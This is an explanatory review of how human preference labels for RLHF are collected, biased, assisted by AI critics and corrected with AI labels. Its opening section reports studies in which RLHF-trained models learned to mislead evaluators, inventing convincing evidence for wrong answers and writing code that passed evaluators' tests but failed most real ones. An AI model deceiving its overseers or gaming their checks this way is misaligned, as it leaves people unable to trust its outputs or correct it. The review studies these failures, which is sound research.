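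When defending a wrong answer on the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled people far less.

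A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this effect ordinary RLHF would produce. They inspected the code and found that the reading task's reward models never received the passages. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward the policy only for sounding as if it knew the answer.

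They reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using the full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder form of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

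Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is partly fair, since reading 5,000 tokens takes most people around 15 minutes and the evaluators had three. But it justifies hiding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies hiding it from the policy, because a developer would normally give the policy the document it has to answer questions about. The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards persuasion rather than accuracy, but they give little idea of how often this happens when the policy has a fair chance of being right.

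Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also raise the larger worry that a method meant to keep AI under control might instead lead people to believe wrongly that they are in control. They cite a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF. Neither version of the reading experiment can confirm or refute this worry. Critiques that help labellers find errors would address the part of the problem that the experiment does show.

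### Tired or distressed labellers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the labeller's own state could also push many labels in one direction. Their main hypothesis is that people under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on such labels would then offer the same to users in distress, and would delay practical advice or a suggestion to seek help.

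A small bias in labelling could have a large effect on the policy. Suppose people label 20% of the pairs while under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Where labellers would otherwise be evenly divided, they would choose the comforting answer 53% of the time. That corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/0.05}$, or about 11. A policy that initially gave that answer half the time would end up giving it 92% of the time.

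Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 people each supply one label, but work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the average shift.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure labellers' strain or its effect on their choices. The evidence they cite on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have repeatedly faced disturbing material, with high quotas and little support. They acknowledge that they have less direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers, and that warm, validating replies could also be a deliberate product decision.

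Their proposed pilot study would compare Tülu 3's answers to distressing and neutral prompts after successive stages of training. It could show whether their measures detect a change in style, but not whether strained labellers caused it. Researchers would need records of what each labeller had been working on, or an experiment that changed the working conditions, to identify the cause.

Tiredness could produce random errors or shared ones. A tired labeller who clicks at random makes the reward model's score gaps smaller. One who stops checking facts and judges by tone or length adds to the shared biases, and if many labellers do this, the agreement rate may rise. Developers could tell which is happening by showing the same pairs in random order, so that some labellers see them early in a shift and others late. Random clicking would move the late votes closer to an even split, while judging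 by tone or length would make longer and more confident answers win more often late in the shift.

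## Does it matter who labels and how they are asked?

Researchers who collect preference labels choose whom to hire, what to tell the labelers and what to ask them. Any of these choices can change the labels, and working conditions might too. Researchers have usually judged the choices by agreement rates or by the accuracy of the resulting reward model. They have rarely collected labels in two ways, trained a policy on each set and compared the policies.

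Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that safety methods relying on human judgement raise questions that machine learning alone can't answer. These include whether researchers can tell good judges from poor ones, whether training improves people's judgement, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another. RLHF projects have since provided partial answers, often while collecting labels for other purposes.

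### Choosing and training labellers

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries before writing instructions for labellers. New labellers then did paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used disagreements to give feedback, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

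It is hard to say how much this care improved the finished model. In the earlier project where labellers rewarded poor summaries, the policy mostly copied sentences from the source text. Stiennon's policies did much better, but the team had also switched to far larger models, changed how it collected labels and modified the training algorithm.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened its contractors in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which needed an average grade of about 6 out of 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Selecting people who already agree with the researchers raises agreement with the researchers almost by definition, so the higher agreement doesn't show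 that the labels are closer to what users want.

The project's other results suggest that screening made little difference to which model labellers preferred overall. A second group of contractors, hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened group did. In another test, the researchers divided the training labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on four of them. It predicted those four groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6% of the time, a drop of about 3 points. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so people from outside the project might have differed more. Nobody trained a policy on the unscreened group's labels to see whether it was worse.

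MultiPref's labellers often disagreed. Each pair of responses has two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers, so the dataset could be used to compare the groups directly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the strength of preferences, but pooled all four labels. A useful test would be to train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then check both against answers with known errors. Checking each model against more labels from its own group would show only which group is easier to predict.

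Researchers have studied the effect of pay even less. Stiennon's team paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This removed one reason to rush, although the minimum speed restored some of the pressure. Neither Stiennon's team nor OpenAI's InstructGPT team varied pay to measure its effect on the labels.

Outsiders can't fill these gaps by studying current practice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found a fair amount about the format of the preference labels but little about how the companies select and train labellers, or how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. More recent documents disclose less. Companies also rarely explain which goal should take priority when two conflict, although a labeller may face that choice many times a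 day.

### What the guidelines decide

An example from Stiennon's project shows how much can depend on such a rule. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other says that she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

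The researchers considered the summary about doubts inaccurate because she never mentions doubts about trying on dresses. They thought the other summary was accurate but missed the point of the post. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with "essence" first and accuracy third. By that order, the four labellers were right, but the three would have been right if the researchers had put accuracy first. A different instruction might therefore have settled the split either way, even though it looks like a difference in taste.

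The same team used a stricter rule when labellers scored summaries for accuracy. A summary could score at most 5 out of 7 if it contained anything, however small, that was not in the post. This rule probably makes scores more consistent, because labellers no longer have to decide how much a small addition matters. Whether it also makes the scores better depends on whether readers care that much about small additions.

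Guidelines can also specify the order in which people read. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, Stiennon's labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post could miss. They also worried that standards would drift as labellers gained experience, so most batches included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and the human-written ones. The share of wins stayed roughly constant. Later projects have added other aids, such as the search tools and AI-written guidelines in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

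Asking about specific faults is another way to make a judgement more concrete. The InstructGPT team dropped the question of whether an output was "potentially harmful" because labellers had to guess how someone might use the text. It asked instead about things they could see on the page, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. Labellers can still answer specific questions wrongly, and Hosking's crowdworkers missed most factual errors. InstructGPT's reward model wasn't trained on these answers about specific faults, so the project doesn't show how they would affect a trained policy.

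### Choosing between answers or rating each one

A labeller can choose between two answers or give each answer a score on its own. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of answers from a small model called Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between the answers in a pair or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item and checked whether the two methods gave the same result:

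| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal by both methods | 13.3% |
| A winner by one method, equal by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the methods disagree on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. The methods favoured opposite answers on only one pair in seven.

Different people also supplied the ratings and the choices, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that separately by comparing one person's choice with the majority of three others', counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% ($27.3 + 13.3 + 45.0/2$). By this measure, ratings and choices differ about as much as two sets of choices do. The comparison isn't exact, because the table combines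 three judgements on each side, which should raise agreement a little. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that the format causes most of the conflict. A better design would have the same people use both formats, and repeat one of them.

The researchers also looked at what the format does to a finished system. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a much larger set of answers in both ways, and they trained one reward model on its ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B to 553 new requests. People compared the picks with answers from an OpenAI model. The table shows how far each reward model raised the win rate above that of a randomly selected answer:

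| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the reward model trained in the same format. This is clear only in the first column, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 requests could easily be chance. A developer would see a sizeable advantage for one reward model when evaluating by choices, but none when evaluating by ratings.

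### What a choice leaves out

Most developers train on choices, which show which answer the labeller preferred but not by how much. Take three replies to the question about the South African president: a correct and careful one (A), a bare but correct "Cyril Ramaphosa" (B), and "Jacob Zuma" (C). A labeller slightly prefers A to B and greatly prefers A to C. Binary labels record both preferences simply as wins for A, so the Bradley–Terry loss treats them identically, and neither label helps to decide between B and C.

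Now suppose the developer treats a slight preference for A as a 65% chance of choosing it and a strong preference as a 95% chance. The score gap between A and B is then $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.6, and the gap between A and C is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. So B scores about 2.3 higher than C and should win 91% of comparisons with it, although nobody has compared the two. Binary labels could show this too, but only if there were enough of them on these pairs or similar ones.

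Labellers often already record how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early project but reduced the answers to wins and losses. Other developers have used the grades by requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences or by giving them more weight, though they have to choose the sizes of those gaps or weights by hand.

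Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. In their model, a labeller perceives the true score gap $d$ with some random error and reports the interval in which it falls. If $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ are the boundaries of grade $k$ in favour of A, then

$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_k - d)$$

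For example, suppose labellers call a gap below 0.5 a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 "slightly better", 1.5 to 3 "better", and anything larger "much better". If A's true lead is 1, a labeller will call the pair a tie 20% of the time, A slightly better 24%, better 26% and much better 12%, and will favour B the other 18%. A single grade is therefore noisy, but it carries more information than a label that only names the winner. Ties are also useful because they pull the two scores together. When people have to pick a winner between nearly equal answers, their labels push the scores apart in a more or less random direction.

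In the most favourable test, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the 433 made by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. However, all the models went through the data eight times, and extra passes had quickly harmed InstructGPT's binary reward model. The average size of an error also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, but two reward models have no common scale, so the new model's scores may simply have been closer together. The best version of the method beat all three hand-tuned ways of using grades in only 7 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks. Grades clearly contain useful information, but the evidence for this way of using them is mixed. The experiments tested only reward models, so they don't show whether a policy would improve.

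Kaufmann and colleagues tried a looser approach that uses only the order of comparisons, from the strongest preference to the weakest. They train the reward model to put larger score gaps on the stronger ones. On MultiPref, where labellers had marked each preference as slight or clear, sorting by these marks raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Sorting by how many of the four labellers agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. A new project would benefit less from that saving, because every pair needs four labels to measure agreement.

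### Speed, time limits and order

Response time would be an easier way to gauge how strongly a labeller prefers one answer, since a website can record it without asking anything. In psychological experiments, people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. But some people read faster than others, and long answers take longer to read, so Kaufmann's team compared times only for the same labeller and for answers of similar length.

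In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the ordinary one to do equally well. On MultiPref's real times, it didn't help. MultiPref's labellers also had to state the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and give reasons, so the recorded times included much more than the choice itself. Recording the time of the first click, before any further questions, would test response time more fairly.

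How much time people get could also matter. Christiano's labellers judged video clips in seconds, and Wen's evaluators had a time limit, but neither team varied the time to see how the judgements changed.

The effect of answer order is easier to check. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened on 47% of pairs. The judge was an old AI model, not a person, but the result shows why a project should randomise the order. Otherwise, if a website always shows the same model's answer first, a habit of favouring the first answer could look like a preference for that model. Randomising turns that habit into noise, which more labels can average out. It doesn't fix a related bias that Lambert mentions, in which the opening words of an answer influence the verdict too much.

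Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect users. For example, someone may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

### Training people to fit the formula

Developers normally choose a formula for human preferences and hope it describes their labellers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead encouraged people to answer as the formula assumes. Their participants watched pairs of short routes in a delivery game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

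Most RLHF methods predict people's choices from partial return, the total reward a route has earned so far. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret, meaning how much a route loses compared with the best possible one, predicts people's actual choices better. Suppose a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin. One vehicle drives three moves directly away from the destination and collects a coin, while another drives three moves towards the destination. The first has the higher partial return, −2 against −3, but it has to drive back and will finish 5 points behind the other. A formula based on regret therefore ranks the second vehicle's route higher.

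Hatgis-Kessell's team tried three ways to influence people's choices. Showing people each route's total or regret made their choices fit the corresponding formula better. Teaching people to calculate one of these figures also improved the fit, with ten participants in each group. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some formulas and settings but not others. Developers could use the training and the new wording in practice, but they couldn't show the figures, because calculating them requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal.

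The experiments also tested Irving and Askell's question of whether training transfers to a new task. After training in the delivery game, participants judged routes in a spaceship game with different scoring. People who had learned to add up points continued to do so. People who had learned to judge by regret followed that formula no more closely than an untrained group did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the long session had tired them.

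Someone who has learned to answer by a formula may no longer be reporting their own preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward. This is convincing in the delivery game, because everyone learned the same scoring rules beforehand, and a coin was worth one point whichever formula a person used. A labeller comparing two replies to a panicking student has no such rules. Telling that labeller to consider how the student will feel next week may change what the labeller values as well as how they report it. And if a person makes up a preference on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues think often happens, there may be no earlier preference to preserve.

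Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research finding that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know an AI system will learn from their answers. They suggest treating preference labels as survey responses, which always depend partly on the question. On that view, a project can't avoid influencing its labellers, but it can choose how and publish the wording of its questions.

A closer fit to the formula doesn't guarantee better training either. Labels from people trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the untrained group's labels did. Labels from people trained to judge by totals fitted the formula better but produced comparatively poor driving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that even unlimited labels based on totals can fail to identify the true rewards in some settings, which is a possible reason. It can't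 be the whole explanation, though, because displaying the totals on the screen had improved the driving in most cases.

The choice between these formulas makes little difference for a chatbot that gives one reply, because the comparison covers the whole task. It matters more when labellers judge only part of an AI agent's long task, because a step that looks productive may make the rest of the work harder.

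### Asking the users

Ordinary users are cheap to ask and know what they wanted from a reply, but they don't have to read both answers before clicking. A company can't easily include test questions with known answers, because users write their own prompts. Users may also favour replies that agree with the beliefs in their prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a quality check that needs no extra questions. The two answers on the screen come from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer a fraction $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

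$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12)$$

where $\eta$ is 1 for someone who always judges properly and 0 for someone who clicks at random. With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model about 37 times in 50. Someone with an attentiveness of 0.2 does so about 27 times. Fifty choices are usually enough to tell these two apart. The company can then discard the labels of users who seem careless, without reading a single prompt. If the models are equally good, everyone's expected count is 25 and the check is useless.

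Cai and Li's study is one of the few to follow a labelling method through to a trained model. They simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained policies on those users' choices with DPO. In four versions of the experiment, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points, even though it left less training data.

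However, these users were all simulated. When a simulated user paid attention, a reward model made the choice, so all attentive users had the same taste, whereas real users' tastes differ. Someone who reads every answer and sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would choose the stronger model less than half the time. The formula can only represent this person with $\eta = 0$, so the company would discard their labels along with those of people who click at random.

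## Can AI help people judge, or stand in for them?

Labellers miss errors in confident writing, and many lack the knowledge to check a program or a historical claim. Developers have therefore used AI in labelling in three ways. An AI model can point out faults to a person, who still makes the choice. People and AI can each label some of the pairs of responses, or an AI model can label every pair, following principles or checklists that people have written.

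The strongest results so far come from people and AI working together. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, people with search engines and AI assistants improved a reward model much more than people or AI models did alone. But almost all of the evidence consists of faults found or benchmark points gained, and few studies have trained a policy on the labels.

### Planted faults

A critique is a written comment that points out a fault in an answer. Labellers who see a model's critiques will probably report more faults, but some may be imaginary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by having people plant faults in answers.

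The experiment used summaries that answered a question about a passage. Some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find, either unaided or with eight critiques written by a model. Unaided labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and aided labellers found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the critiques very probably helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 73% of the unaided labellers' comments valid and 71% of the aided labellers' comments valid, so the aided labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

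Critiques also lowered labellers' ratings of model-written summaries. Working alone, labellers found fault with 54% of these summaries, and the average rating was 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found fault with 78%, and the average rating was 4.9.

The same model could also give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had a flaw. Saunders's team compared these verdicts with the critiques across models of different sizes, and found no clear sign that the critiques caught up with the verdicts as models got larger. Larger models may therefore still detect flaws that they don't describe, and a labeller can't check a verdict that doesn't say what the flaw is.

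### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The team also asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique had to mention. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

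The planted bugs were important for training. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. Someone who can't tell whether a program is correct may also be unable to judge a criticism of it.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques that people had written with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the 60% result as people with help outperforming people without it, and adds that the company was starting to build such critics into its labelling. But that figure measures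 which critiques raters preferred, not how often labellers judged the code correctly.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese's team could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for each extra comment. They didn't know which balance would give the best labels.

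A critic can improve labels or make them worse, depending on how well labellers can check its reports. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. The critic reports 16 of these bugs, but also falsely reports a bug in 24 of the other 80 programs. A labeller who ignores the critic and passes every program makes 20 mistakes. One who believes every report makes 28, from 4 missed bugs and 24 false reports. One who accepts the correct reports and rejects three-quarters of the false ones makes 10.

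The contractors did check CriticGPT's comments and often deleted them. The critiques they wrote with its help contained fewer invented bugs than those it wrote alone. At the same rate of false reports, people working with CriticGPT also wrote more complete critiques than CriticGPT did alone.

OpenAI has since faced the same trade-off with an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. Labellers who have to use a critic that raises too many false alarms might instead stop checking its comments.

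### From finding faults to choosing an answer

RLHF usually needs people to choose between two answers, and neither project found a clear benefit from giving them model-written critiques for this task. Saunders's team had first tried giving critiques to people who were comparing summaries, and treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the gain from model-written ones was small enough to be due to chance.

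McAleese's team gave contractors one correct and one incorrect solution to a hard programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect it had too little computing power, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one, while the critic wrote one critique of each.

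These models are several generations old, and current critics may do better. But finding an extra fault changes a preference label only if it changes which answer the labeller thinks is better. When both answers have faults, a critic that finds more of them in the better answer could lead the labeller to choose the worse one.

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a labeller had rated flawless. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

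This is good evidence that a single labeller can approve an answer that has problems. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless answers in general. The contractors may also have accepted some false criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, because the comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but said it might not, because critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones that affect many labels in the same direction.

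### The Skywork labelling loop

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. More than 99% of the collected pairs contained AI-written prompts or answers. People checked only a small fraction of the pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators made roughly 100,000 judgements between them over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per judgement.

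Before anyone labels a pair, an AI model describes the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators then label some of the pairs with this description in front of them. They have to check facts with a search engine and get an AI assistant to run any code. They can also consult other AI models, but must make the final decision themselves.

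These human labels test a reward model trained on AI labels. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose. The program then retrieves $k$ similar pairs that nobody has checked:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight similar pairs to the next round of labelling. A pair it gets right with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and one with $p = 0.9$ adds only one. That round therefore concentrates on the kinds of pairs that the reward model misjudges.

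Several AI models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model judges a pair several times, and the program combines the votes within each model and then across models. The program adds the combined labels to the training data for the next reward model, and the loop starts again.

The loop ran eight times and covered about a million pairs, leaving tens of millions without human labels. Liu's team filtered these using the AI labellers, the best reward model from the loop, and a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels. In an experimental version, the team also reversed the discarded pairs' labels and trained on them. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When two older reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with only 71% and 60%.

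### What people added to the loop

The researchers had the same annotators label three sets of pairs under different conditions to find out which part of the human work mattered. They did this only for the first round, because repeating the whole loop would have taken too long. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
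| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description as well | 1.1 |
| Search, AI assistants and the full instructions as well | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. In a separate test of the first round, labelling by AI models alone added 0.1 points, and showing them similar pairs with human labels added 0.9.

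Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial. But the annotators behind the largest gain had help from leading AI models, and annotators who were given only the conversation did little better than AI models alone. The AI models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the ones used in the early rounds apparently couldn't search the web.

In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion.

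Liu's team also ran all eight rounds without human labels:

| Training data | Score after round 1 | Score after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, plus reversed pairs | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added almost 5 points by the end, and 8.5 when pairs with reversed labels were included. Reversing discarded labels helped only when human labels had guided which pairs to discard. These results are stronger evidence for human labels than the first-round tests because they show the labels' effect building up over the whole loop.

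But these are all benchmark scores, and the labels in most of the benchmarks came from automatic methods. Annotators also worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded any pairs they couldn't decide on. The researchers acknowledge that their strict instructions may miss minority preferences.

One result suggests that the reward model learned to separate quality from style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size.

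The researchers also trained policies, starting from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 34.4 with an older 27-billion-parameter reward model and to 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter one. AI judges score these tests, and the researchers didn't train a policy with a reward model from the AI-only loop, so we can't credit the gain to the human labels in particular.

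### Who should label which pairs

Routing means sending each pair of responses to a person or an AI model, depending on whose label is likely to help more. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance.

Some figures from the Skywork project show why the choice matters. Liu's team relabelled its human-checked pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

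| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with similar examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

Suppose half of a project's pairs are objective, half are subjective, and the budget allows people to label only half. Average agreement is 75.5% if people label the subjective pairs and AI labels the rest, but 72% if people label the objective pairs instead. People are better than AI on both kinds here, but their advantage is larger on the subjective pairs.

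The table's comparison is biased towards the combined methods, though, because the original labels came from people using AI tools, and methods that work in much the same way should agree with those labels more. The table's results also seem to conflict with the researchers' view that AI models judge mathematics and code more reliably than human annotators. But they could both be true, because the objective pairs include many other tasks, such as checking facts.

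Liu's annotators started with the objective pairs, which is roughly the opposite of what this calculation implies they should do. They had a practical reason, because many of the ambiguous pairs had no clear winner. In some, both answers just asked the user to clarify a vague question. But this approach leaves the fewest human labels on the pairs where AI is the worst substitute for people.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

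Another way to divide the work is to have AI label everything and use a small human sample to measure the AI's bias. Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. On a separate random sample of 200 pairs, it picks the longer answer 71% of the time, while people pick it 58% of the time. Subtracting this 13-point difference from 70% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 57% of the 10,000 pairs.

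The same correction works during training. A gradient $g$ describes how a set of labels would change the model, and the corrected gradient is

$$g = g_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\big(g_{\text{AI, large}} - g_{\text{AI, small}}\big)$$

where "small" means the pairs with both kinds of label, "large" means the pairs with AI labels only, and $\lambda$ sets how much use to make of the AI labels. With $\lambda = 1$, the example becomes $58 + (70 - 71) = 57$. The AI model's bias affects both terms in the brackets equally, so on average it cancels.

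The small human sample still limits precision. If the AI model picks the longer answer and people the shorter one on 14% of pairs, and the reverse happens on 1%, the correction has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Millions more AI labels would hardly reduce the correction's error, because nearly all of it comes from the human sample.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, propose correcting only part of the bias when the human sample is too noisy to justify a full correction. With many more AI labels than human ones, the best share to correct is

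$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the AI labels' bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the variation in human labels that the AI labels don't explain. In the example, $a$ is about 0.96. If the AI model's bias were 2 points instead of 13, $a$ would be about 0.4, because a full correction would add more error from noise than it would remove from bias.

Frankel's team trained reward models with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs and tried four AI labellers for the rest. The table shows accuracy on new pairs:

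| AI labeller's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Both pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction lowered accuracy when the AI labeller was poor, and ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, the labeller was an untrained network, whose guesses contain no information about preferences, yet adding them with ABC-Align raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Something else about the method must have helped, and it may have helped in the other rows too.

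In most of their other experiments, Frankel and colleagues simulated AI labels by flipping correct labels at random. Random errors largely average out, so we can learn little from those experiments about biases such as a preference for longer answers.

The correction works only if people label a random sample. If they see only difficult pairs, the bias measured on those pairs may not apply to the rest. A project that routes difficult pairs to people should also have them label some pairs chosen at random.

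The correction can also be too small if labellers use AI themselves. If labellers in the example secretly copied 30% of their answers from the same AI model, the measured excess would shrink from 13 points to about 9, and the corrected estimate would be 61% instead of 57%.

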